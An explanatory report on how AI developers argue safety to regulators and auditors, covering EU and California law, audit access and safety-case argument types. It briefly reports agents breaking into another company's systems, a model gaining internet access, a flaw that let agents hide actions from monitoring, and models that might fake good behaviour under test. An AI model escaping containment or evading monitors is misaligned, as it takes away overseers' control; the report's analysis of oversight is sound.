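# Safety cases and benefit claims in AI developers' submissions to regulators and auditors

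## What do AI developers submit, and who reads it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are starting to do the same. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts.

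The statement followed a series of security incidents. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment (that the model reliably acts as its developers intend), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed that training on 1 October, three days after the statement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

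OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and did not claim that it could already write a full one. It conceded that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside the company or by customers. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

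A submission is any document or statement about a system's risks or benefits that a developer gives a regulator, auditor or outside evaluator. Safety cases are one kind, and published reports that the law requires also count. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over the developer. An auditor is an outside party that checks the developer's claims under a law or contract, or at the developer's invitation. Many submissions also contain benefit claims, which are statements of the good a system does or will do, offered as a reason to allow it. People make ex ante judgements before release, based on forecasts, and ex post judgements after release, based on what happened.

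### Claim, argument and evidence

At its simplest a safety case has three parts. For one harm, the use of a chatbot to make a biological weapon, a miniature version could read:

- Claim: under the planned access rules, the chance that the model causes an attack with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
- Argument: an attacker would need help with certain laboratory steps, and the model cannot give useful help with any of them.
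- Evidence: test results on those steps, a report by outside testers who tried to extract such help, and an account of how experts chose the steps.

The threshold in the claim comes from a sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which offers it as an illustration, not an adequate standard. The paper adds a further component, scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. Its hypothetical developer leaves a margin for a year of gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once improvements to the model use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

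The developer bears the burden of proof because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. This separates a safety case from a folder of test results or a checklist of good practice. A model may fail every question in a biology test, but that supports a claim of safety only if someone explains why those questions represent the work a real attacker would do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found this step missing from one published template for AI, which attached evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

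### Where safety cases came from

Britain's nuclear industry had safety cases first. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires a plant to hold a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson 2002, *Safety Cases*). Other industries introduced similar requirements after accidents. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and the Seveso disaster in Italy two years later led to a European directive and then, in 1984, to British rules that made manufacturers write safety reports. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Britain's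 railways came under a similar regime. Requirements in aviation vary more. The Ministry of Defence requires safety cases for military aircraft (Sujan, Habli and colleagues 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*), while *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov 2021) describes aviation as a field where few rules require them and some operators write them anyway. In all these industries the regulator sets a goal and leaves the operator to show how it has met it, which suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

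That flexibility is much of the appeal of safety cases for AI, where the idea arrived in 2024. Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework that year, and Buhl and colleagues followed in October. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies that set out how each will assess and limit the risks of its models. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, think AI has adopted the method only in part. In aerospace, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system retires, whereas the AI versions mostly cover whether tests of an existing model have found anything wrong with it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that even in the older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners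 consider them effective.

### Who reads the documents, and what they can check

The first readers are inside the company. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines have another team member write a dissent identifying weaknesses in the safety case, which the training team must answer. The head of safety, the chief scientist, and a research head or vice president then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Other developers have comparable arrangements. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) lists internal councils at Google DeepMind, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. Such readers can in principle see everything the safety case's writers saw, but they belong to the organisation that wants to proceed.

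**Regulators.** In the European Union, developers that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the EU AI Office a Model Report, which justifies the risk that remains after safeguards. California law requires developers to disclose how they manage risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public document that addresses both sets of requirements. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

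A regulator can check more when it has access to more than the submitted document. Wilkinson describes how British inspectors check the safety case for an oil platform. Specialists assess the text, visit the platform to compare it with practice, and investigate incidents. They have found that some safety cases made poor installations look better than they were, while others undersold well-run ones. Once the regulator has accepted a case, an operator that departs from it commits an offence. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a site visit would be officials running their own tests and reading the developer's logs. A regulator that receives only a report can judge whether the reasoning is coherent, but not whether the tests took place as described.

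A regulator also needs a standard to check submissions against. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an opinion piece from June 2026, argued that the US government had in effect begun to license frontier releases even though nobody, including officials, knew what a developer had to show. If so, developers could not know whether the evidence they submitted was enough.

**The public.** Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests, capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which periodically assess the overall catastrophic risk from its models. Anyone can compare these documents with earlier editions and with the company's promises, and can repeat some of the tests on the released model. Outsiders cannot examine unreleased versions, full test transcripts or results that the developer left out. Even basic facts may be missing. Stanford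 CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on what they disclose, marks an entry on the sources of training data "Not disclosed". Sujan and colleagues note that safety cases in other industries are usually confidential too.

Outside auditors can see far more, on terms that the developer negotiates. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. No law required these agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. Depending on the task, auditors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training). Transluce also receives safety case documentation.

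Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Readers of the published report may therefore have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

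The assessors' access is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

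*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines levels of assurance for such arrangements. "Limited assurance" means a few weeks of work on one system, mostly through the interface customers use. "Moderate assurance" takes months and adds staff interviews, a look at the company's wider practices, and extensive internal documents, such as unredacted safety cases. OpenAI's programme gives assessors some of the access of the moderate level but covers narrower questions. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

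When an auditor finds a problem, there may be no outside confirmation that the developer has fixed it. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

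Developers also testify at legislative hearings, answer governments' public consultations and write statements for summits. Safety claims mix easily with promotion here. In a report on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the security of its research supercomputers and, in the same sentence, credited them with enabling "industry-leading models in both capabilities and safety". Legislators can question a witness and call others who disagree, but they can rarely test a model or inspect a developer's records themselves, so they depend on other people's checks.

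### Why these documents are hard to judge

A developer gains from persuading the readers of its submission, because approval lets it train, release and sell its model. If it fails to persuade them, it has to wait, which is expensive. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that meeting stricter security standards in 2026 brought significant costs and delays to its research.

There is nevertheless a good reason to let the interested party write the case. Wilkinson argues that whoever creates a risk should have to manage it, and that only the operator knows an installation well enough to analyse it. Writing the case can also expose dangers. While writing its case, one offshore operator discovered that long stretches of its pressure relief piping had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent about £6 million on modifications. But the operator's knowledge also lets it decide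 what the reader sees. Sujan and colleagues record the criticism that safety cases have at times become a "tick-box" exercise. They trace it to the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, led by Haddon-Cave (2017), who called the loss an accident waiting to happen.

The central claims are also predictions. On the day of release, no one can check whether a model will contribute to a mass killing in the coming year, or whether it will speed up the discovery of medicines. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with nuclear power, where extensive risk assessment is routine. He calls the key risks of AI "poorly understood and speculative" and warns that a mature understanding could easily take decades. He argues that companies should adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, and he accepts that many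 will be poorly justified at first.

Such claims take a long time to test. Zotov treats an accident as proof that a safety case has failed in some way, but the absence of an accident proves much less. If the true yearly chance of catastrophe from a model were one in a thousand, ten thousand times the limit in the miniature case above, the model would still get through its first year without one 999 times out of 1,000.

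## What does the law require developers to show or forbid them to say?

Because nobody can check these forecasts in advance, the main laws on frontier AI regulate what developers write. California also forbids developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk. Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to prove that their models will have any benefits.

### The EU Model Report

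The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies in this position may receive more requests for information.

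Under the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report has to contain:

- a description of the model, its training, its expected uses and the principles that should govern its behaviour
- the developer's reasons for proceeding
- the risk assessment, including every test result relevant to understanding the risks and an account of elicitation, the effort testers made to bring out the most the model can do
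- the safeguards and their limitations
- available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part
- anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient design.

The developer's reasons for proceeding are the closest thing in current AI law to a safety case. The developer must explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. It must also list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this explanation and describe how it reached its decision to proceed, including any influence outside evaluators had.

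The Code leaves each developer to define "acceptable" risk. In a separate framework document, the developer divides each risk into tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and justifies how it uses those tiers to keep risk acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The developer also estimates the probability and severity of harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. The Code sets no limit comparable to the one in ten million per year that Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration. Two developers could therefore accept quite different levels of risk and both follow the Code, if each can defend its criteria to the AI Office.

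The safety margin allows for the possibility that an assessment is too optimistic. A model may improve after the tests, the testers may have failed to draw out its full ability, or attackers may get around the safeguards. The developer also has to consider how accurate similar past assessments have been. Suppose it considers the risk unacceptable once a model scores 80 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If better prompting has typically added 15 points to such scores within a year, a model that scores 70 has too little margin.

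The developer must update the report when the justification weakens, which can happen after further training, new tools, a serious incident or a discovery that the original tests were unsound. If a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, the developer must finish the update before releasing the changed version. The developer must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

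OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its arrangements under the Code, is looser than the Code on updating reports. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update a report, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception omits "materially" and also requires that the model's propensities (its behavioural tendencies) and affordances (the tools and access it has) have stayed the same. The gap is larger on harmful manipulation, one of four risks for which the Code requires measurable tiers. OpenAI's public summary sets out no tiers for this risk and describes its approach as "exploratory". The unredacted framework that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

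The AI Office can check a developer's summary of its tests against at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the developer cannot send only flattering transcripts. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100, five samples have only about a 5 per cent chance of including such a run, but the AI Office can ask for more.

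The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late. The developer must meanwhile supply an interim version with its reasons for proceeding, so the model may already be on sale when the Office receives the evidence behind those reasons. The public sees at most a summary, from which the developer can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards.

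### How the Commission has used its powers

Signatories have followed the Code since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

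Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine requires intent or negligence, and one ground is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". "Incomplete" covers selective disclosure, in which a developer reports only true findings but omits unfavourable ones. The phrase shares a clause with the duty to answer the Commission's formal requests, so it may cover only those answers. The Commission can close that gap by formally requesting the same documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a company remains responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers supplied it.

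The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes a shift from cooperative supervision to an expectation that companies already have their documents ready.

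By October the AI Office was asking about the summer's security incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, acknowledged that the companies had filed incident reports but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Even an honest report can be incomplete because, according to Virkkunen, companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

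In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Any such case will have to settle whether the Act applies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute its reach, with some arguing that it covers models on the market but not models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing. In the official's view, they begin to apply when a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Code is broader, since signatories commit to assessing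 risk continuously, including during development. But Article 101 punishes infringements of the Act and mentions the Code only as a factor in setting the fine, so a breach of the Code alone may not be enough for a fine.

The AI Office also needs people who can read technical submissions critically. In a 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting asked for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit. A later Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

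### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a disclosure law. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or require an official to approve models. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have further duties.

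The law concerns "catastrophic risk". Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* describes this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The statute excludes risk from information publicly accessible in similar form elsewhere. In this respect, it addresses marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it.

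California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and to follow it. With a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of these risks and any involvement of outside evaluators. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a system card containing this information satisfies the reporting requirement. System cards began as voluntary publications, but SB 53 has given some of them legal weight.

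Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Because the framework is binding, a promise that a developer makes only in another document may be harder to enforce under SB 53. OpenAI (2026), for example, kept practices that go beyond the legal requirements out of its Frontier Governance Framework and in its older Preparedness Framework.

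SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). The law makes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*).

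The exception covers a statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer announces that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and the claim turns out to be wrong. The exception protects the developer if it believed the claim and had tested the model sensibly. If its own staff had warned that the tests were too easy, it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. If it already had contrary results when it made the announcement, it would also struggle to show good faith.

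The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote names only large developers. The ban on false statements also covers smaller developers, but they do not face this penalty for breaking it. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

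A comment under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban encourages companies not to discuss catastrophic risk at all, since silence is safer than a statement that a court might find misleading. This objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but less for the frameworks and transparency reports that the law requires. The good-faith exception should also protect a frank forecast that turns out wrong, though cautious lawyers may still prefer vague wording.

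Outsiders will often lack the records needed to expose a false statement. Developers can redact published documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or cybersecurity, as long as they justify the redactions. Employees are therefore an important check, and California law protects those who report suspected violations to the government, including false statements about catastrophic risk.

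### New York, Illinois and California's other bills

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the attorney general could sue large developers over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

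Unlike SB 53, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with enough access could compare a developer's public statements with its internal records.

Two California bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, proposed private organisations that would certify developers under the attorney general's supervision. Certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Developers would therefore have gained directly from persuading the certifier, so the certifier's independence would have been crucial. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

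### Voluntary arrangements and Anthropic's draft bill

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and has no penalty of its own, so a company that abandons its commitment to outside assessment risks its reputation but not a fine. But a developer that falsely claimed to be following safety controls could violate California's SB 53, which bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, even if it promised those controls only in a voluntary agreement.

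Federal testing before release is also formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up the programme, part of which is classified. Hyperdimensional claimed that this was licensing in practice and cited two cases. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. Hyperdimensional's author used to work in the White House and notes that he is not speaking for OpenAI. Even without a published standard, developers are bound by Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code. It makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government on a matter within its jurisdiction, whether or not the speaker had a duty to speak.

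Anthropic has proposed replacing this arrangement with a statute. In October 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* described a draft that would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. The government could block a release if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. These thresholds resemble the ones California's SB 53 uses to determine what a developer has to disclose, but Anthropic's draft would use them to determine whether the developer may release the model. The government could find it hard to prove that a risk is imminent, because harm is difficult to forecast before release.

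| Regime | Main documents | Reader | What the developer must show | Sanction for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Model Report, answers to formal requests | AI Office, with a summary for the public | Risk is acceptable by criteria the developer sets and justifies, with a safety margin | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries | Public and Office of Emergency Services | How it manages risk, and that it follows its framework | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
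| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Framework, incident reports | Public and state authorities | Similar to SB 53, in more detail | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House Accord | Outside assessments | Assessors | No legal standard | None of its own |
| US federal testing | Material for government testers | Federal officials | No published standard as of June 2026 | Criminal liability if the falsehood is knowing and wilful |

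### Do benefits count, and is it illegal to exaggerate them?

Under the EU Code, benefits cannot make an unacceptable risk acceptable. A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable, and the measures governing that decision include no step for weighing benefits against harm. The AI Act's definition of risk likewise combines only the probability and severity of harm. However, a recital to the Code encourages safeguards that reduce biosecurity risk without needlessly weakening useful biomedical capabilities, so a developer could mention benefits when choosing between two safeguards that both reduce the risk enough. Benefits may also influence the decision less openly, because the developer sets its own risk tiers and may consider commercial or social value when doing so.

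SB 53 does not require developers to weigh benefits or forbid them from doing so. If a developer's framework provides for weighing benefits, the law requires the developer to follow it. The reported terms of Anthropic's draft refer only to harm. Federal testing leaves the most room for benefit claims, because officials have no published standard and can consider any argument they find relevant. Hyperdimensional, for example, argues that only broad release can deliver the economic and defensive benefits of frontier models.

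Exaggerating a benefit is harder to punish under these laws than understating a risk. The SB 53 ban covers only catastrophic risk, so a developer that overstated a model's medical value would not violate it unless the claim also misled people about that risk. The EU's ban on misleading information has no such limit, so the Commission could in principle fine a developer that inflated a model's benefits in answer to a formal request.

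Consumer law applies more directly to benefit claims. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive commercial practices, and the Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. A company that advertises a 30 per cent cut in the time doctors spend on notes needs evidence for that figure. The claim that AI will help to cure disease is much harder to challenge, because it specifies no product or date. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from misleading consumers about a product's characteristics, and lists "benefits" and "risks" among them. Both laws deal mainly with what companies tell customers, so they would not usually cover a claim made only to a regulator.

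Rule 10b-5 under US securities law separately protects investors by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, including shares in private companies. It requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission used other provisions of securities law against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. The two firms paid $400,000 in total.

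If OpenAI or Anthropic offered shares to the public, its prospectus would face a stricter rule. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue a company over a material misstatement in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The statutory protection for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings. A sincere forecast that proves wrong is not automatically unlawful, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A forecast of scientific breakthroughs could therefore be misleading if the company concealed internal studies with contrary findings.

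Securities law also gives companies a reason to describe risks fully, because a specific warning helps protect them if the harm occurs. A developer may therefore be more candid about a risk in its prospectus than in its system card, and a regulator can compare the two.

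## How does a safety case argue that a model is safe enough?

Under the EU Code, a developer has to explain why the risk from its model is acceptable but can choose how to present the explanation. A safety case is one way to do this. The developer starts with a broad claim that nobody can test directly, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and divides it into narrower claims until it reaches ones that evidence can support.

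### Building the case step by step

The developer first defines the system and the setting in which it will be used. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 framework draws on methods engineers use to study how machines fail, count everything the deployment depends on as part of the system: the model, the software around it, the staff who review suspicious conversations and the procedure for restricting access. The setting changes what the developer has to prove. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, but one that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cannot recall the copies. If the definition is vague, reviewers cannot tell what the argument covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that an outside team could not establish whether "internal deployment" in a safety case published by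 Google DeepMind extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Next the developer defines the unacceptable outcome. "The model will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague, so Clymer and colleagues replace it with specific events, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. The developer also has to say how much harm counts as unacceptable and how likely it may be. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1 per cent limit on the chance of catastrophe during deployment. They recommend lower limits for more extreme harms, so the limit for humanity losing control altogether would be far lower than the limit for an event that kills 100 people.

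The developer then splits the top claim into subclaims. It can divide a risk into parts, for instance by listing the kinds of cyberattack a model might assist and arguing that none poses an unacceptable risk. This works only if the list is complete, which the developer must argue separately. The developer can also replace something hard to measure with something measurable, such as a score on a test of finding security flaws, but it must then argue that the test resembles real work. Clymer and colleagues also check for interactions, since many copies of a model might together do something that no single copy could.

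The developer supports the lowest-level claims in the structure with evidence such as test scores, experiments with human volunteers, expert opinion, company records or independent reviews. It then searches for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument.

Google DeepMind argued that a model pursuing its own aims would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops less skilled people. The reviewers looked for cases where ordinary oversight had failed to prevent severe harm even though no stealth was involved. They cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and a 2012 software error that made the trading firm Knight Capital send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers'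 own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike losses exceed it, and that one counter-example is enough to put the premise in doubt.

The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0. Under its rules, a claim with an unanswered defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top-level claim. The developer can disprove the defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or assess the remaining risk and openly accept it.

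Finally, the developer states when the case expires. Clymer and colleagues limit each case to a fixed period, after which the developer needs a new assessment, and want auditors to withdraw approval sooner if new evidence undermines the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a business builds products on another company's model, the supplier may change the model without notice. The business could then have a safety case for a system it no longer runs.

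### Four reasons to think a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues illustrate four arguments that an AI model is safe by comparing the model to a potential robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the potential robber is an infant, is in jail, or does not steal, or if the head of a reliable security service vouches for the diamond's safety.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without restrictions. The developer needs tests that approximate the dangerous activity and reason to believe that the testers brought out the model's full ability. It must also show that the testers were nearly as inventive as a real attacker. The argument fails if the model performs the dangerous task well. It can also fail after release if the model becomes more capable, for example when users connect it to better tools.

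In a safeguard argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of causing harm and claims that protections prevent it. Protections against misuse might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and checking who gets access. The developer has to show that determined testers could not get past these protections. It also has to keep the weights secure, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters. A new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to ignore its restrictions, can invalidate the argument at any time. Developers can make a similar argument about a model they do not trust, claiming that containment and monitoring would stop it from causing harm even if it tried.

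In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause harm but reliably will not. The developer observes the model in a wide range of situations and explains why the good behaviour should continue after release. This is difficult to explain because users collectively try far more than any test team can, and a rare input may trigger behaviour that never appeared in testing. A model might also behave well only while it recognises a test or waits for a better opportunity to cause harm. To rule this out, a developer could try to show that the model is not faking, or examine its internal workings to find out whether it represents its own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues expect both approaches to need fundamental advances in research.

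A developer would use a deference argument when people can no longer assess the most advanced systems themselves. The developer would ask trusted AI advisers whether a new model is safe. It would first have to show that the advisers judge safety at least as well as human decision-makers and that they report honestly. Showing that they are honest requires a trustworthiness argument, with all its difficulties. An adviser trained in much the same way as the model it assesses may also share the model's faults.

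A developer can combine these arguments. For example, it could argue inability for biological weapons and rely on safeguards for cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments towards deference arguments as models become more powerful. They rated 16 specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very capable systems, and no argument got the top rating on all three.

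### An inability argument about cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model does not add unacceptably to cyber risk. It assumes that someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the model's benefits into account, so the argument itself does not consider benefits. It divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which experts understand well enough to list and test for, and novel ones.

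For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each naming an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical training uses the AI model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer must show that the AI model would not give this person "uplift", meaning it would not make them as effective as a more skilled attacker, such as a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues begin with the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less reliable for AI than for people, because models sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard.

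Testers cannot let the model attack a real power grid, so they give it proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Some exercises test finding flaws, for example by identifying the file and lines of code that contain one, and others test exploiting them. To set a pass mark, the developer ideally gives the same exercises to novices and apprentices who have only an internet search to help them. Suppose novices solve 10 per cent of the flaw-finding exercises and apprentices solve 40 per cent (these figures are invented). The inability claim then holds only if novices working with the model stay below 40 per cent.

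Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters at this point. A developer in a hurry to release may choose exercises that its model does badly on. Volunteers may also try less hard than criminals would, which makes the comparison with real attackers uncertain. Outside experts can check the choice of exercises, but recreating a criminal's motivation is harder.

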